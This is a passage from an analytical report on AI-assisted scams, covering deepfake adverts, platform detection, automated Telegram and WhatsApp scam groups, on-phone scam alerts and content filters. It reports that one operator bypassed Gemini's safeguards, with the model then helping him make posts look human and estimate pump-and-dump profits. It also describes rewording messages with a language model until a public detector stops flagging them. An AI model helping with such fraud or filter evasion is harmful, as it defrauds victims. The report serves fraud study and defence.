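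In testing, face matching more than doubled the number of celebrity scam adverts that Meta detected and removed. User reports of such adverts, as a share of all advert impressions, fell by 22 per cent in the first half of 2025. Meta attributes the fall to several measures, including face matching. However, people report only the deepfakes they recognise, so if the fakes became more convincing, reports could fall while the number of victims rose.

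Google relies on a similar measure but reports a larger change. It says it removed more than 700,000 accounts after it began suspending advertisers who used AI-generated impersonations of public figures, and that reports of these adverts fell by 90 per cent in 2024. Better fakes alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the suspensions probably reduced the number of adverts.

The companies' headline totals are less informative. Meta (2026) says it removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* says the company removed 602 million adverts under the policies most closely associated with scams. It also says that, of all the adverts Google blocked or removed, over 99 per cent were stopped before anyone saw them. These percentages leave out scam adverts that the companies never caught.

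Both companies also verify advertisers' identities, which makes it harder for a banned scammer to return under a new name. In Australia, 98 per cent of the Google adverts that people saw in 2025 came from verified advertisers, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. The share of Meta's advertising revenue that came from verified advertisers rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 70 per cent in 2025, and Meta aims to reach 90 per cent by the end of 2026. Meta says the remainder will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop, so the policy's effect will depend on how well Meta judges risk.

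The best evidence on verification comes from Taiwan and Singapore, which require it. Reuters reported that in Meta's internal tests, verification immediately cut scam adverts there by up to 29 per cent. Taiwan's digital ministry, which has an interest in defending its policy, reports a 96 per cent fall in investment scam adverts. That figure covers a longer period, in which Taiwan also introduced its own AI scanning, a reporting site and other measures, so verification cannot explain the whole fall.

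Some of the local improvement came from shifting the adverts to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the adverts more often to people elsewhere. Meta's staff concluded that verification in one country would move the harm to others unless the company enforced it everywhere.

Verification is also easier to evade when advertisers can rent accounts. Horwitz rented access to advertising accounts through intermediaries for $30 or less each, after telling them he wanted to run banned adverts. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese advertising business found that advertisers used AI to make fake identity documents. A syndicate can therefore use AI both to create an endorsement and to pass the advertiser identity check.

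### What Meta earns from scam adverts

Meta projected that 10.1 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods, according to internal documents reported by Reuters. This projection is the source of the $16 billion figure that Rhode Island's attorney general cited. In another document, Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, which earned it about $7 billion a year.

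Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it had counted many legitimate adverts. He would not provide a corrected figure. A Meta executive later said "real scams" might have made up 3 to 4 per cent of 2024 revenue, or $5 billion to $7 billion, according to The Media Leader. That is far below $16 billion, but close to the internal estimate for the higher-risk adverts alone.

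These figures do not measure how much Meta earned from deepfakes. The closest figure is an internal estimate that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from adverts that presented "higher legal risk". These included adverts that falsely claimed to represent a public figure or consumer brand, but also other deceptive adverts, and impersonation can be done without AI.

The documents also suggest that Meta's policies, as well as its ability to detect fraud, limited what it removed. It banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud, and let suspected advertisers below that threshold keep buying adverts at a higher price. Stone said the higher price was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. When Meta's software flagged adverts bought through its main Chinese agencies,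 the company waited for a human review before removing them. That review could take days, and a more accurate deepfake detector would not have shortened the wait.

In early 2025 Meta also told the team vetting suspicious advertisers not to take action that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of total revenue, according to the documents. Stone said this was not a hard limit. He said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent over 18 months, and that Meta fights scams because neither users nor honest advertisers want them. A company can want fewer scams and still hesitate to pay for removing them. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 per cent.

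Meta had expected penalties of up to $1 billion, much less than it earned from the adverts. The European case could change that calculation, because the maximum fine is 6 per cent of turnover, according to Markovic (2026) in *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook*. On Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be almost $10 billion.

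## How far scam channels and groups can run without people

Software can already post to a scam channel overnight, greet newcomers, screen them and send them on to the next stage. Two security companies believe they have found whole investment groups in which software played the experts and the satisfied members, but neither has proved it.

A channel is easier to automate than a group because only administrators post in a channel, while in a group several characters have to answer the newcomer and one another. In the table, "documented" means investigators found software doing the task in a real scam without a person writing or approving each message.

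| Task | Status of automation | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | Documented | A Telegram channel published AI-written posts while its owner slept |
| Answering newcomers | Documented for the first contact | A chatbot played the receptionist in a dating scam |
| Playing satisfied members | Documented for announcements, suspected for conversation | A model wrote notices about fictitious winners |
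| Screening targets | Documented | Chatbots asked for preferences or personal details |
| Passing targets on | Documented | A chatbot sent men to Telegram with a tracking link |
| Pressing for large payments | Not documented | People posing as "mentors" did this in the dating scam |

### Patriot Bait, a channel with one operator

Patriot Bait was a cryptocurrency fraud aimed at American conservatives. In May 2026 researchers at a security company came across the operator's exposed files, so they could read his instructions to the AI as well as his posts. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a lone Russian speaker who posed as an American veteran on a public Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers.

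He opened the channel in February 2021, when followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory were moving to Telegram after Facebook and Twitter had banned many of them. At first he mostly forwarded other channels' promotions of dubious crypto tokens. From January 2023 he posted links to news stories with a few QAnon keywords. He started using AI-made images in September 2025 and later switched to posts written entirely by AI.

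He built a set of scripts called "Quantum Patriot" for these posts. The scripts gave Google's Gemini a news story and prompted it to find a hidden plot and write in the veteran's voice. He had bypassed the model's safeguards. The scripts sent him each draft privately for approval, but he could turn this step off and let them publish on their own.

He woke after the first night to find that the channel had posted every 20 minutes without a break, and that Russian slang had slipped into the English. He complained to Gemini, which changed the script to post at more human hours. The channel then stopped posting between 3 and 6 a.m. Eastern Time, sent a greeting at 7 a.m., and published its main posts between 11 a.m. and 4 p.m.

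In April 2026 he also tried to automate conversation by launching a chatbot that posed as a terminal of the "Quantum Financial System", a secret future banking network that some QAnon followers believe in. Users could ask three questions a day and got more questions by recruiting others. He asked Gemini how much one pump-and-dump (similar to a ramp-and-dump) would make once the bot had 5,000 active users. The bot was not working properly when Trend Micro examined it.

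He made little money. He announced a sale of a token called HYPE, but blockchain records show that something disrupted the scheme before it produced meaningful returns. He did empty at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet, and he had posted a fake wallet app that gave him remote control of subscribers' computers, but this hacking did not depend on how well the AI wrote. He also spent almost nothing, because he ran Gemini on API keys that were probably stolen.

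Trend Micro, which sells security software, concludes that one person with AI can now do what used to take a team of writers, social media managers, IT workers and programmers. That may be true of the hacking and the servers, but the same man had already run the channel alone for more than four years by forwarding posts and pasting links. Trend Micro gives no subscriber count from before the AI posts, so there is no way to tell whether those posts attracted subscribers.

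AI did not create his audience either. *The Conspiracy Money Machine* (2023) identified 17,829 Telegram channels linked to conspiracy theories and found that crowdfunding tied to such theories had raised about $71 million. Some people in this audience were evidently willing to pay. The HYPE sale was cut short, so it is not a fair test of whether they would have paid an AI-written veteran.

### Date Bait, a chatbot with a staff behind it

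Date Bait, a Cambodian operation that OpenAI described in February 2026, automated more of the conversation with targets. It was a romance and task scam, in which victims paid to complete a series of "missions". Its adverts targeted Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and linked to a chatbot receptionist. The chatbot screened each man by asking him to choose a type of woman and relationship from a menu, then sent him to Telegram with a promo code and a tracking link.

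On Telegram, human operators using ChatGPT shared the work with automated replies. They directed the men to fake dating platforms, where a feed showed model-written announcements congratulating fictitious clients on completing missions, unlocking bonuses and winning prizes. A "mentor" then took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing for increasingly large payments, such as a "VIP card" or a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers demanded an invented fee, which they called the "kill".

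A chatbot handled the first reception of targets, but the operation still had staff, including a department called the "Reception Team". ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and wrote daily reports that listed the workers assigned to each target. The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI doesn't give the number of workers, so even if these figures are accurate, they don't show whether the chatbot let each worker handle more targets.

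Much of the design would suit an investment scam. A chatbot could ask newcomers about their savings and trading experience instead of their taste in women. The feed of winners serves the same purpose as the screenshots of winning trades in the Morocoin clubs, and the invented fees are nearly identical.

Automating an investment club's fake members would be harder than automating a feed of announcements, which readers can't question. A newcomer to the club can ask another member which broker he used or why he sold, and the answer has to agree with what that member wrote earlier and with real share prices. The software would have to keep the answers consistent for dozens of characters at once, possibly for months.

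### Chatbots and handovers in investment scams

Investment scammers already use chatbots for routine steps. In a study centred on Vietnam, Group-IB found fake trading platforms that opened with a chat window instead of a registration form. Visitors had to give the chatbot basic identity details to continue, which kept out people the scammers had not selected. When users clicked to add money, the chatbot gave them a bank account number or a cryptocurrency wallet address.

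A fixed menu could do all of this without a language model, and Group-IB did not confirm any use of AI, although SC Media called the chatbots "AI-powered" in its account of the findings. One chatbot's software contained messages about queues and support tickets, which suggests that a person could take over the conversation.

Group-IB also found a tool for making screenshots of conversations that never happened. The scammer types every message and sets the names, times and delivery marks by hand. Group-IB predicts that someone could add AI to such tools.

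Compounds have had more specialised software for passing targets between workers. C4ADS found that the company behind SCRM Champion wanted the software to show whether a colleague had already contacted a target, and that it advertised automatic transfers and follow-ups. A related product, WorkGram, was advertised as able to message many Telegram groups with one click and reply automatically. These details come from adverts and a job posting, so they don't establish how well the software worked. The company shut down in December 2025 and blamed hackers.

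### Groups whose members may be software

The best-known possible example of an AI-run investment group is what the security company Check Point calls the "Truman Show" operation, after the film about a man whose whole town is a TV studio. It began in October 2025 with text messages that impersonated a financial firm, promised returns above 70 per cent and invited people to a WhatsApp group. The group Check Point describes was in Hebrew and had around 90 members, led by two "experts" with AI-generated profile pictures. Members never disagreed, and some wrote privately to newcomers about their profits. After several weeks, the experts offered access to a supposed AI trading platform through an app in Apple's and Google's official stores. The app only displayed pages from the scammers' server.

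Check Point has good evidence that the members were fake. Their phone numbers were unreachable internet numbers that caller-ID databases linked to unrelated people, and their profile pictures had no history online. The group also reported a share trade at a price the stock never reached that day. But people running fake accounts would leave the same traces. In the staged WhatsApp group that OpenAI uncovered, for example, the scammers had composed every line themselves.

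The evidence of automation is weaker. Stray Arabic and English words appeared in Hebrew messages, which suggests that a language model or translation program produced the text, though a worker could have pasted it into the chat. The messages also had few typing errors and similar timing, but a simple script can post prepared messages on a schedule. Instant, sensible answers to unexpected questions would be much better evidence. Check Point says messages arrived instantly, but it gives no reply times and describes no such questions.

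Check Point's claims vary in strength. It "assess[es]" that the attackers used language models and says that many participants "appeared centrally controlled or automated", but it also calls the operation "fully synthetic". In March 2026 Dave Meister of Check Point told a Philadelphia television station that the group chat was "completely A.I.-generated" (Han, 2026, *"Truman Show Scam" bilking unsuspecting victims out of money*). OECD's *AI-Powered 'Truman Show Scam' Creates Synthetic Realities for Fraud* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to "significant financial losses", but Check Point gave no total for losses or victims. The company also used the case to promote its mobile security product.

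A second candidate comes from Infoblox, a company that sells security based on domain names. Its researchers answered adverts that impersonated Japanese financial experts and ended up in groups on LINE, a messaging app popular in Japan. An "expert" passed them to an "assistant", who led them to a class with a "teacher" and other "students". The students shared success stories, and the organisers offered people who kept taking part points redeemable for prizes such as a massage chair.

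Infoblox's researchers concluded that they were talking to chatbots, probably AI-driven, because replies came very quickly at any hour, the chatter seemed scripted, and the conversation continued smoothly when it accidentally changed language. But human workers could also handle a change of language with the kind of translation software compounds use, and could reply at any hour by working in shifts. Infoblox also says that the scams "no longer require teams of human operators", but its researchers did not pay and so never saw the final stage. For that they relied on Japanese media reports, one of which described a victim who had lost up to ¥10 million, or about $63,000.

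In both cases the researchers saw only what a target would see. The evidence from Patriot Bait and Date Bait is much stronger because it includes the operators' own instructions to the models. Without such records, a researcher inside a group could test for automation by sending every "student" a different, unusual question at once. If 30 of them gave relevant answers within seconds, a handful of workers could hardly have typed the replies. Slow answers would not show whether people or software wrote them, because software can add delays, as it did in the seven-day WhatsApp trial.

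### What studies of many channels have measured

Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, examined 83 Telegram channels that invited subscribers to join crypto pump-and-dumps. They collected data on 3,677 operations from May 2021 to January 2025 and simulated buying and then selling each token at the time of the operation. In 71.5 per cent of operations the token was a trap, because its code let subscribers buy but not sell. The organisers profited from 99.3 per cent of the trap operations the researchers analysed and made more than $7 million in total.

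One of the traps, a token called VAULT, shows how little writing this takes. On 11 October 2022, seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT, the token's creator funded four other accounts with cryptocurrency and gave them permission to trade. The creator then made 30 small trades so that the token looked active. At 14:00 a Telegram channel announced VAULT as that day's target, and 33 accounts spent about $1,589 on it and received nothing. Minutes later the four accounts drove up the price with large purchases, which made the scheme look like an ordinary pump-and-dump.

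The four accounts took the place of satisfied members without writing any messages. Across all the traps, such accounts were 10.6 per cent of the participants but made 92 per cent of the sales by value. The announcements followed near-identical templates, with only details such as the token's name changed, so a scammer has little need of a language model to post them.

Cernera and colleagues did not set out to measure AI, and researchers who have studied automated or AI-written messages have found them hard to count. In *TeraGram* (2026), a large collection of Telegram data, registered bots made up 0.4 per cent of users and sent 0.14 per cent of messages. Automation could be more common than this in scam channels, because most of the collection consists of channels where only administrators can post, and the researchers left administrators' use of bots for later work. A channel like Patriot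 Bait's could be fully automated without adding to the count. Much of the data also predates modern language models.

Wording is also an unreliable guide to whether a person or a language model wrote a message. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of messaging scams that people had posted on Reddit, found that more than 95 per cent resembled other scams in meaning but not in sentence structure. Both language models and people can produce this kind of variety, and the researchers could not tell which had written the messages. *TeleTwin* (2026), which concerns political influence campaigns on Telegram, notes that AI-text detectors have limited reliability on short posts in several languages. Skilled operators also mix automated accounts with human ones, so researchers increasingly look for accounts that act together instead of judging each one separately.

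### Whether automation has increased the number, reach or takings of scams

There is little evidence that AI-run channels and groups have increased the number of scams. Infoblox linked more than 23,000 domains to the scams it investigated and saw about 4,000 new ones a month. But scammers can register domains in bulk with ordinary software, and they discarded the ones with random names after about four months. The number of domains is therefore a poor measure of the number of groups or victims.

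Automation has more plausibly increased reach. Translation and automated greetings can let each worker handle more targets, but Date Bait still had staff behind it, and the Poipet network was still recruiting "chatters". The Next Web therefore overstates the change when it argues that generative AI removed the limit that the need for trained staff had put on how many people a network could work on at once. AI also helps to fill groups. One operation, probably in Cambodia, used OpenAI's models to write text messages inviting people to WhatsApp groups, and sent them in bulk to American numbers.

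A WhatsApp group holds up to 1,024 members, and even without AI, one person can tell them all to buy a share with a single message. For the Nasdaq-listed share in its Australian case, Group-IB estimated that two or three full groups could have supplied enough buyers to move the price. AI saves almost no work on the group message, but it could save much more on the private conversations that persuade each member to act on it.

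Estimates of scam revenue need checking before anyone attributes the revenue to automation. In the same investigation, Group-IB estimated that a network of fake crypto platforms took in about $187 million. It had found just over $90,000 in deposits to one platform and extrapolated to 208 connected platforms. But $90,000 multiplied by 208 is about $19 million, a tenth of the published figure, and even that assumes the one platform was typical.

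Investment Executive reported Chainalysis's finding that the average payment to a crypto scam rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. Chainalysis took the increase as a sign of more sophisticated targeting, but the average covers scams with and without AI. If AI were behind the increase, operations that bought AI tools should receive larger payments than the rest, and Chainalysis's figures suggest that their payments were only slightly larger.

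Among the Telegram channels described here, those that used templates had the best-documented profits. The $7 million that Cernera and colleagues traced averages about $84,000 for each of the 83 channels over nearly four years. Patriot Bait's operator had a model that could write all day, but his token sale earned him almost nothing.

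## Whether encryption is what prevents detection

Encryption prevents WhatsApp from reading the conversations in an investment club, but Telegram can read the channels on its own platform. Scammers use both apps, so encryption cannot be the only reason scams go undetected. WhatsApp can also catch many scam accounts without reading messages, and phones can check messages for signs of a scam without sending them to the platform.

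### What each platform can read

Telegram encrypts ordinary chats, which it calls "cloud chats", only between the user's device and its own servers, where it stores them. Cloud chats include both private conversations and groups. Secret chats are end-to-end encrypted, but they are always one-on-one, according to Telegram's *End-to-End Encryption, Secret Chats*. Encryption therefore doesn't prevent Telegram from reading an investment club's group chat.

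Telegram splits the keys to cloud chats and keeps the parts in different jurisdictions, so courts in several countries would have to order it to hand over any data. It says it has never disclosed a user's messages to a third party. The split protects users from governments but does not stop Telegram's own software from checking messages. Telegram's privacy policy allows automated algorithms to analyse cloud chats "to stop spam and phishing", according to a copy captured in August 2026 by ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies.

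WhatsApp can read messages from its encrypted personal chats only if a participant passes them on.

| Type of chat | Can WhatsApp read it? | Can Telegram read it? |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one chat | No | Yes, except for secret chats |
| Group | No | Yes |
| Channel | Yes, by default | Yes |

Encryption does prevent WhatsApp from looking for repeated scripts across groups, which would be a very useful clue. An organisation that runs dozens of clubs will probably reuse its scripts, so software that could read every group might find the same "professor" giving the same lecture in each. Telegram can compare groups this way, but repetition is becoming a less reliable clue because a language model can reword every copy.

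### Why scam channels survive on Telegram

Telegram's public channels work much like a social network, as described in Cryptography Engineering (2024), a blog critical of the app's encryption. Yet some scam channels have lasted for years. Patriot Bait had been running in public for more than five years when Trend Micro found its operator's files. The 83 pump-and-dump channels that Cernera and colleagues studied announced their targets in near-identical messages, so fairly simple software could have detected them.

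Telegram had blocked 24,954,440 groups and channels in 2026 by early September, or about 100,000 a day. It attributed 394,655 of these to child abuse material and 173,437 to terrorism. It does not publish a separate figure for fraud, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the other 24.4 million or so were scams. The daily number varies widely. TASS, the Russian state news agency, which tracks Telegram's counter, reported nearly 543,000 blocks on 1 January 2026 but 150,286 over two days in late March. A banned operator can open a new channel, so a high total may partly reflect the same people returning.

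Telegram has more than a billion users, too many for people to read everything they post. Telegram says it has used machine learning to find prohibited content since 2015 and added newer AI tools in early 2024. Scale is therefore a weak explanation for failing to catch announcements that follow a template, although much of the pump-and-dump data predates the newer tools. Scale better explains failing to catch channels like Patriot Bait, where most posts were conspiracy stories, or a channel that looks like honest enthusiasm for a coin until the price collapses. Moderators would have to investigate those cases, and having too few moderators could cause long delays. Whether that happens is hard to check because Telegram's safety overview does not give the number of moderators.

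Telegram's policies are a better-documented explanation. Its moderators proactively monitor the "public parts of the platform", according to the company's description of itself on the European website Better Internet for Kids. It largely leaves private groups alone. Telegram states in its guidance on copyright complaints that it does not process any requests about private groups and chats. If it handles fraud complaints the same way, a club that people can join only by invitation link has considerable protection, even though Telegram could read its messages.

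Legal pressure also seems to influence how Telegram moderates content. Telegram has dedicated procedures for terrorist content under a European regulation, for intimate images under an American law, and for copyright. People can report a scam with the general "Report" button, and anyone a scammer is impersonating can use a special contact. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) wrote that Telegram had reportedly deleted more than 373,000 posts or channels in April 2025 at the request of Russia's censorship agency. Telegram says it refuses to take part in politically motivated censorship, but if the report is right, it can remove far more than it usually chooses to.

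Money could also be a factor, because Telegram has sold adverts in some public channels since 2021 and so has a reason to keep popular channels open. But the evidence for this is much weaker than it is for Meta, whose internal documents described limits on what its anti-scam staff could cost the company. The best-supported explanations are Telegram's policy on private groups and the lack of strong legal pressure over fraud.

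### What WhatsApp can see without reading messages

WhatsApp can first detect a scam when the scammers register their accounts. A scam compound needs many phone numbers, and registering them in bulk can leave a pattern, such as hundreds of new accounts from one location. WhatsApp uses machine learning to look for fake accounts, fraudulent activity and bulk messaging, according to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud*.

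These methods can work before any conversation begins. In August 2025 WhatsApp announced that it had removed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of the year. Clair Deevy, WhatsApp's external affairs director, said the company had disabled them before the criminal organisations "could use them", according to The Star's *Meta says working to thwart WhatsApp scammers* (2025). If so, encryption did not hinder their detection, because they had not yet sent any scam messages.

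Once an account is active, metadata can reveal unusual behaviour regardless of what the messages say. A romance-baiting operator may contact hundreds of strangers, most of whom never reply, and the fake members of an investment club may appear together in one group after another. But shops, recruiters and estate agents also contact many strangers, so banning accounts on metadata alone would remove some honest businesses. Metadata is also much less useful against a patient operator with only a few long conversations, who looks like someone with friends abroad.

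Group invitations offer another opportunity to detect fraud. India's cybercrime centre has described a retired scientist from Mumbai who lost money after someone added him to an unknown WhatsApp group, according to The New Indian Express' *Centre's I4C warns against investment scams on WhatsApp, Telegram* (2026). WhatsApp now alerts users when someone outside their contacts adds them to a group, as BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says* reports. The alert opens an overview with the group's creation date and number of members, according to *Meta Launches New Anti-Scam Tools for WhatsApp and Messenger*, a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. A newcomer who sees that a group was created last week might doubt members who claim a year of profits from it.

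When the invitation is in a Facebook advert, Meta can review the advert, see the group's advertised name and follow the link before anyone joins. Encryption becomes a serious obstacle only later. In the Mumbai case, the supposed experts persuaded the scientist to download a fake trading app through a private link. If they sent that link in the chat, WhatsApp could not have checked it unless someone reported it.

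Scammers also spread their activity over several services so that each company sees only part of it. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) describes a campaign that tried to use text messages, ChatGPT, TikTok, Telegram and cryptocurrency as well as Meta's own apps. Its opening messages, written with ChatGPT, led people to WhatsApp, and the scammers then moved them to Telegram. There, according to the trade publication Finance Magnates, the targets did small tasks such as liking TikTok videos, saw fake earnings, and finally had to deposit real money. Even if WhatsApp could read every message on its service, it would have missed the demand for money. Companies can reduce this problem by exchanging leads, as WhatsApp and OpenAI have done.

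### How a reported message reaches WhatsApp

A recipient's phone has to decrypt a message to display it, so it can send WhatsApp a readable copy if the recipient reports the sender or group. According to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*, WhatsApp receives the last five messages from that sender or group, the account or group ID, and the time and type of each message, such as text or video. It does not notify the reported person or group.

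Reporting messages does not break the encryption, because a participant chose to share them, as someone might show a letter to the police. This distinction caused confusion in 2021, and the news organisation ProPublica had to clarify in an article that WhatsApp's reviewers examine only messages from conversations that users have reported, according to Beebom's *WhatsApp Clarifies Spam User Reports Do Not Undermine End-to-End Encryption*.

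Five messages may be too few to reveal a slow scam. In romance baiting, they could be a greeting, a photograph of lunch and some questions about the victim's day. In a busy club, they could all come from fake members congratulating the professor. According to Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*, the company reviews up to 30 recent messages when someone reports a Messenger conversation. Letting WhatsApp users choose which messages to report could help reviewers without giving the company access to anyone else's chats.

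Reports often come late as well, because people have to suspect a scam before they report it. Many of the Morocoin investors may have had little reason to suspect one until they tried to withdraw their money. When someone reports a WhatsApp group, WhatsApp also removes them from it, and they need a new invitation to return. A member who reports the club as a fraud therefore can't warn the others there unless they are invited back.

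### Why account removals do not measure prevented losses

The 6.8 million removals averaged about 1.1 million a month. Meta says WhatsApp bans "tens of millions of accounts per month" for all reasons, so these removals were probably a small part of its enforcement. Later figures are hard to compare with the 6.8 million. By October 2025 Meta had removed more than 8 million scam-centre accounts that year, according to ThaiCERT, but this total may include accounts on other platforms. For the whole of 2025, Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) gives 10.9 million scam-centre accounts, all on Facebook and Instagram.

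In September 2026 Meta announced that it had removed another 3.7 million accounts that year with help from Singapore's police, according to Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026). But more than 3.6 million of the removals took place in July, and most of those accounts were inactive and had no content, according to Digi.no's *3,7 millioner svindelkontoer er fjernet fra Facebook og Instagram* (2026). The same cooperation had led to about 113,000 removals from January to June.

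Removing an unused account can prevent a future scam, but only if the scammers cannot easily replace it. Suppose a syndicate needs 1,000 working accounts and registers 10,000 because it expects to lose most of them. WhatsApp could ban 9,000 without reducing the number of people the syndicate contacts. If the syndicate then registered 20,000 and WhatsApp banned 19,000, removals would more than double, but the number of victims might not change.

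Removing an account in the middle of a scam may not protect the victim. A scammer who has spent weeks building trust can write from a new number and claim to have lost their phone, or may already have moved the victim to Telegram. To show whether enforcement is improving, WhatsApp could publish the time between an account's first message to a stranger and its removal. It could also estimate how often people who had been talking to a banned account soon heard from another account in the same network.

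### Scam warnings on the phone

WhatsApp's optional Scam Alert feature became available on 8 December 2026, according to *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning* (Starks, 2026). That article described the release as complete, while *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts* (Pogorelec, 2026) described it as still under way. If the model on the phone detects a likely scam, WhatsApp pauses the chat before the user can type a reply. It then shows any groups the user and sender share and where the sender is writing from, which could expose a supposed New York adviser who is writing from Cambodia.

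Because the model ignores saved contacts, it will miss a scammer who has hijacked a friend's account, as Notebookcheck's *WhatsApp Scam Alert* points out. A romance-baiting operator can avoid detection more simply by asking the target to save the number. Users can also mark a chat as trusted, which permanently stops Scam Alert from flagging it. A scammer who has already won someone's trust might explain the warning away as a mistake.

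Meta trained the model on scam conversations that users had reported, so it may be worse at detecting scams that people don't recognise until their money is gone. Because Meta publishes the model, a scammer can also test a message against it, have a language model reword the message, and repeat until it no longer triggers a warning. Scammers will also be able to download any improved version that Meta releases.

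Phone makers offer similar protection, mostly outside WhatsApp and Telegram. Google Messages has scam detection on by default for texts from non-contacts, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. It covers SMS, MMS and RCS, a newer standard for text messages, so it could catch a "wrong number" text but not the conversation that follows on WhatsApp. Google also checks phone calls for scams on its Pixel phones in 12 countries and has begun extending this to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. Apple (2025) added call screening, on-device spam protection and an option to screen messages from unknown senders. Screening gives little protection once the user has decided to talk to a stranger.

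There is little public evidence on how well these tools work. Google says its call detection is "already helping millions of users", but that does not show how many scams it catches or how often it is wrong. Meta describes classification on the phone as accurate. It will treat it as a sign of false alarms if its anonymous totals show many people trusting a chat after seeing a warning.

That measure has a serious flaw. A successfully deceived victim will also mark the scammer as trusted, and the count would treat the correct warning as a mistake. The victim can also choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages to improve the model. Unless someone checks them, they could train the model to treat a skilled scammer's messages as harmless. The count also leaves out scams that never trigger a warning. Because the model is public, independent researchers could run a better test, using complete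 scam conversations and a large sample of ordinary ones.

### How false alarms outnumber scams

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when scams are rare. In this invented example, there are 10 million chats, of which 1,000 are scams. The detector catches 95 per cent of the scams and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent chats:

Scams caught = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

False alarms = 9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999

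Only 950 of the 10,949 warnings are correct, or about one in 12. The table shows what happens if the detector catches more scams, or if it checks only chats with strangers, assuming that there are 1 million such chats and that they include all the scams.

| Detector | Innocent chats checked | Scams caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,999,000 | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
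| Catches 99% of scams | 9,999,000 | 990 | 9,999 | 9.0% |
| Checks only chats with strangers | 999,000 | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |

Checking fewer innocent chats greatly increases the share of warnings that are correct, while catching more scams barely changes it. That is a good reason for Meta and Google to exclude saved contacts from the checks, but it lets a scammer escape them by becoming a contact.

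A false alarm becomes more likely as a conversation gets longer if the detector judges each message separately. If each message has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, an innocent chat of 100 messages has an almost 10 per cent chance of at least one. Judging the conversation as a whole could reduce these errors.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does with a flagged chat. If it only displays a warning on the phone, about 10,000 people in the original example are interrupted needlessly, and they may start to ignore warnings if most are wrong. If it automatically reports the chats, the company receives about 10,000 innocent conversations. If it automatically bans the senders, thousands of people could lose their accounts. A detector good enough for private warnings may be far too inaccurate for reporting or bans.

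### Whether checking on the phone weakens privacy

Scam Alert avoids digital rights groups' main objections to compulsory scanning because it is optional and does not report what it finds. The remaining dispute is about whether those limits will stay in place, and whether it is safe to put software that analyses private messages on so many phones.

A company or government could secretly send a particular person a model that looks for something other than scams, such as political speech. Meta has designed Scam Alert to prevent this. Before releasing any version of the model, Meta records its digital fingerprint in a public log, and Cloudflare signs the record with a key that Meta does not hold. The phone rejects any model that does not match a logged fingerprint. It also requests the model through a relay that hides its internet address, and randomly chooses its own group when Meta tests different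 versions. Users can see which messages the model checked and what it concluded.

These protections are much stronger than a promise not to look. But they depend on the WhatsApp app, which Meta writes and updates, carrying out the checks properly. Outside researchers can inspect the app, so they might discover a change, though not necessarily before it reached users.

The statistics that WhatsApp collects create a smaller risk. Phones send their counts to secure hardware, which combines them and adds random noise before Meta sees the totals. Meta acknowledges that the hardware's guarantees are "not absolute", but the counts contain no messages. If the protection failed, an attacker would learn much less than from a system that sent suspicious chats to the company.

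Senders have privacy interests too. A person who writes to a stranger cannot tell whether the stranger's phone is analysing the messages. If the recipient wrongly suspects a scam and reports the chat, WhatsApp receives the sender's last five messages without the sender's knowledge. Recipients can already show a private message to anyone, but automatic warnings may lead them to report innocent people more often.

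The hardest risk to prevent by technical means is a new law ordering messaging companies to turn detection on for everyone and report the results. Meta's public log would help expose a secret change to the model, but it would not stop a company from openly obeying such a law.

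## What AI developers can detect and stop

Unlike WhatsApp, AI developers can read the text that scammers request, but most of it looks harmless. A request to translate "Did you sleep well?" into Italian could come from a scam compound or from someone with an Italian partner. Developers learn more from how an account behaves over time, where its traffic comes from and what other companies know about its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic have used such clues to find and ban large scam networks, but there is little evidence on how long the bans keep them out.

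### Why filters miss friendly messages

A content filter labels or blocks text it classifies as harmful, usually one message at a time. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that companies offer to chatbot developers. They could not ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each type. Each romance-baiting dialogue covered seven days of first contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on these scams checked 40 per cent of these dialogues. If a filter flagged even one message, the researchers counted the whole dialogue as flagged.

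| Type of dialogue | Flagged by Meta's Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI's Moderation API | Flagged by Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
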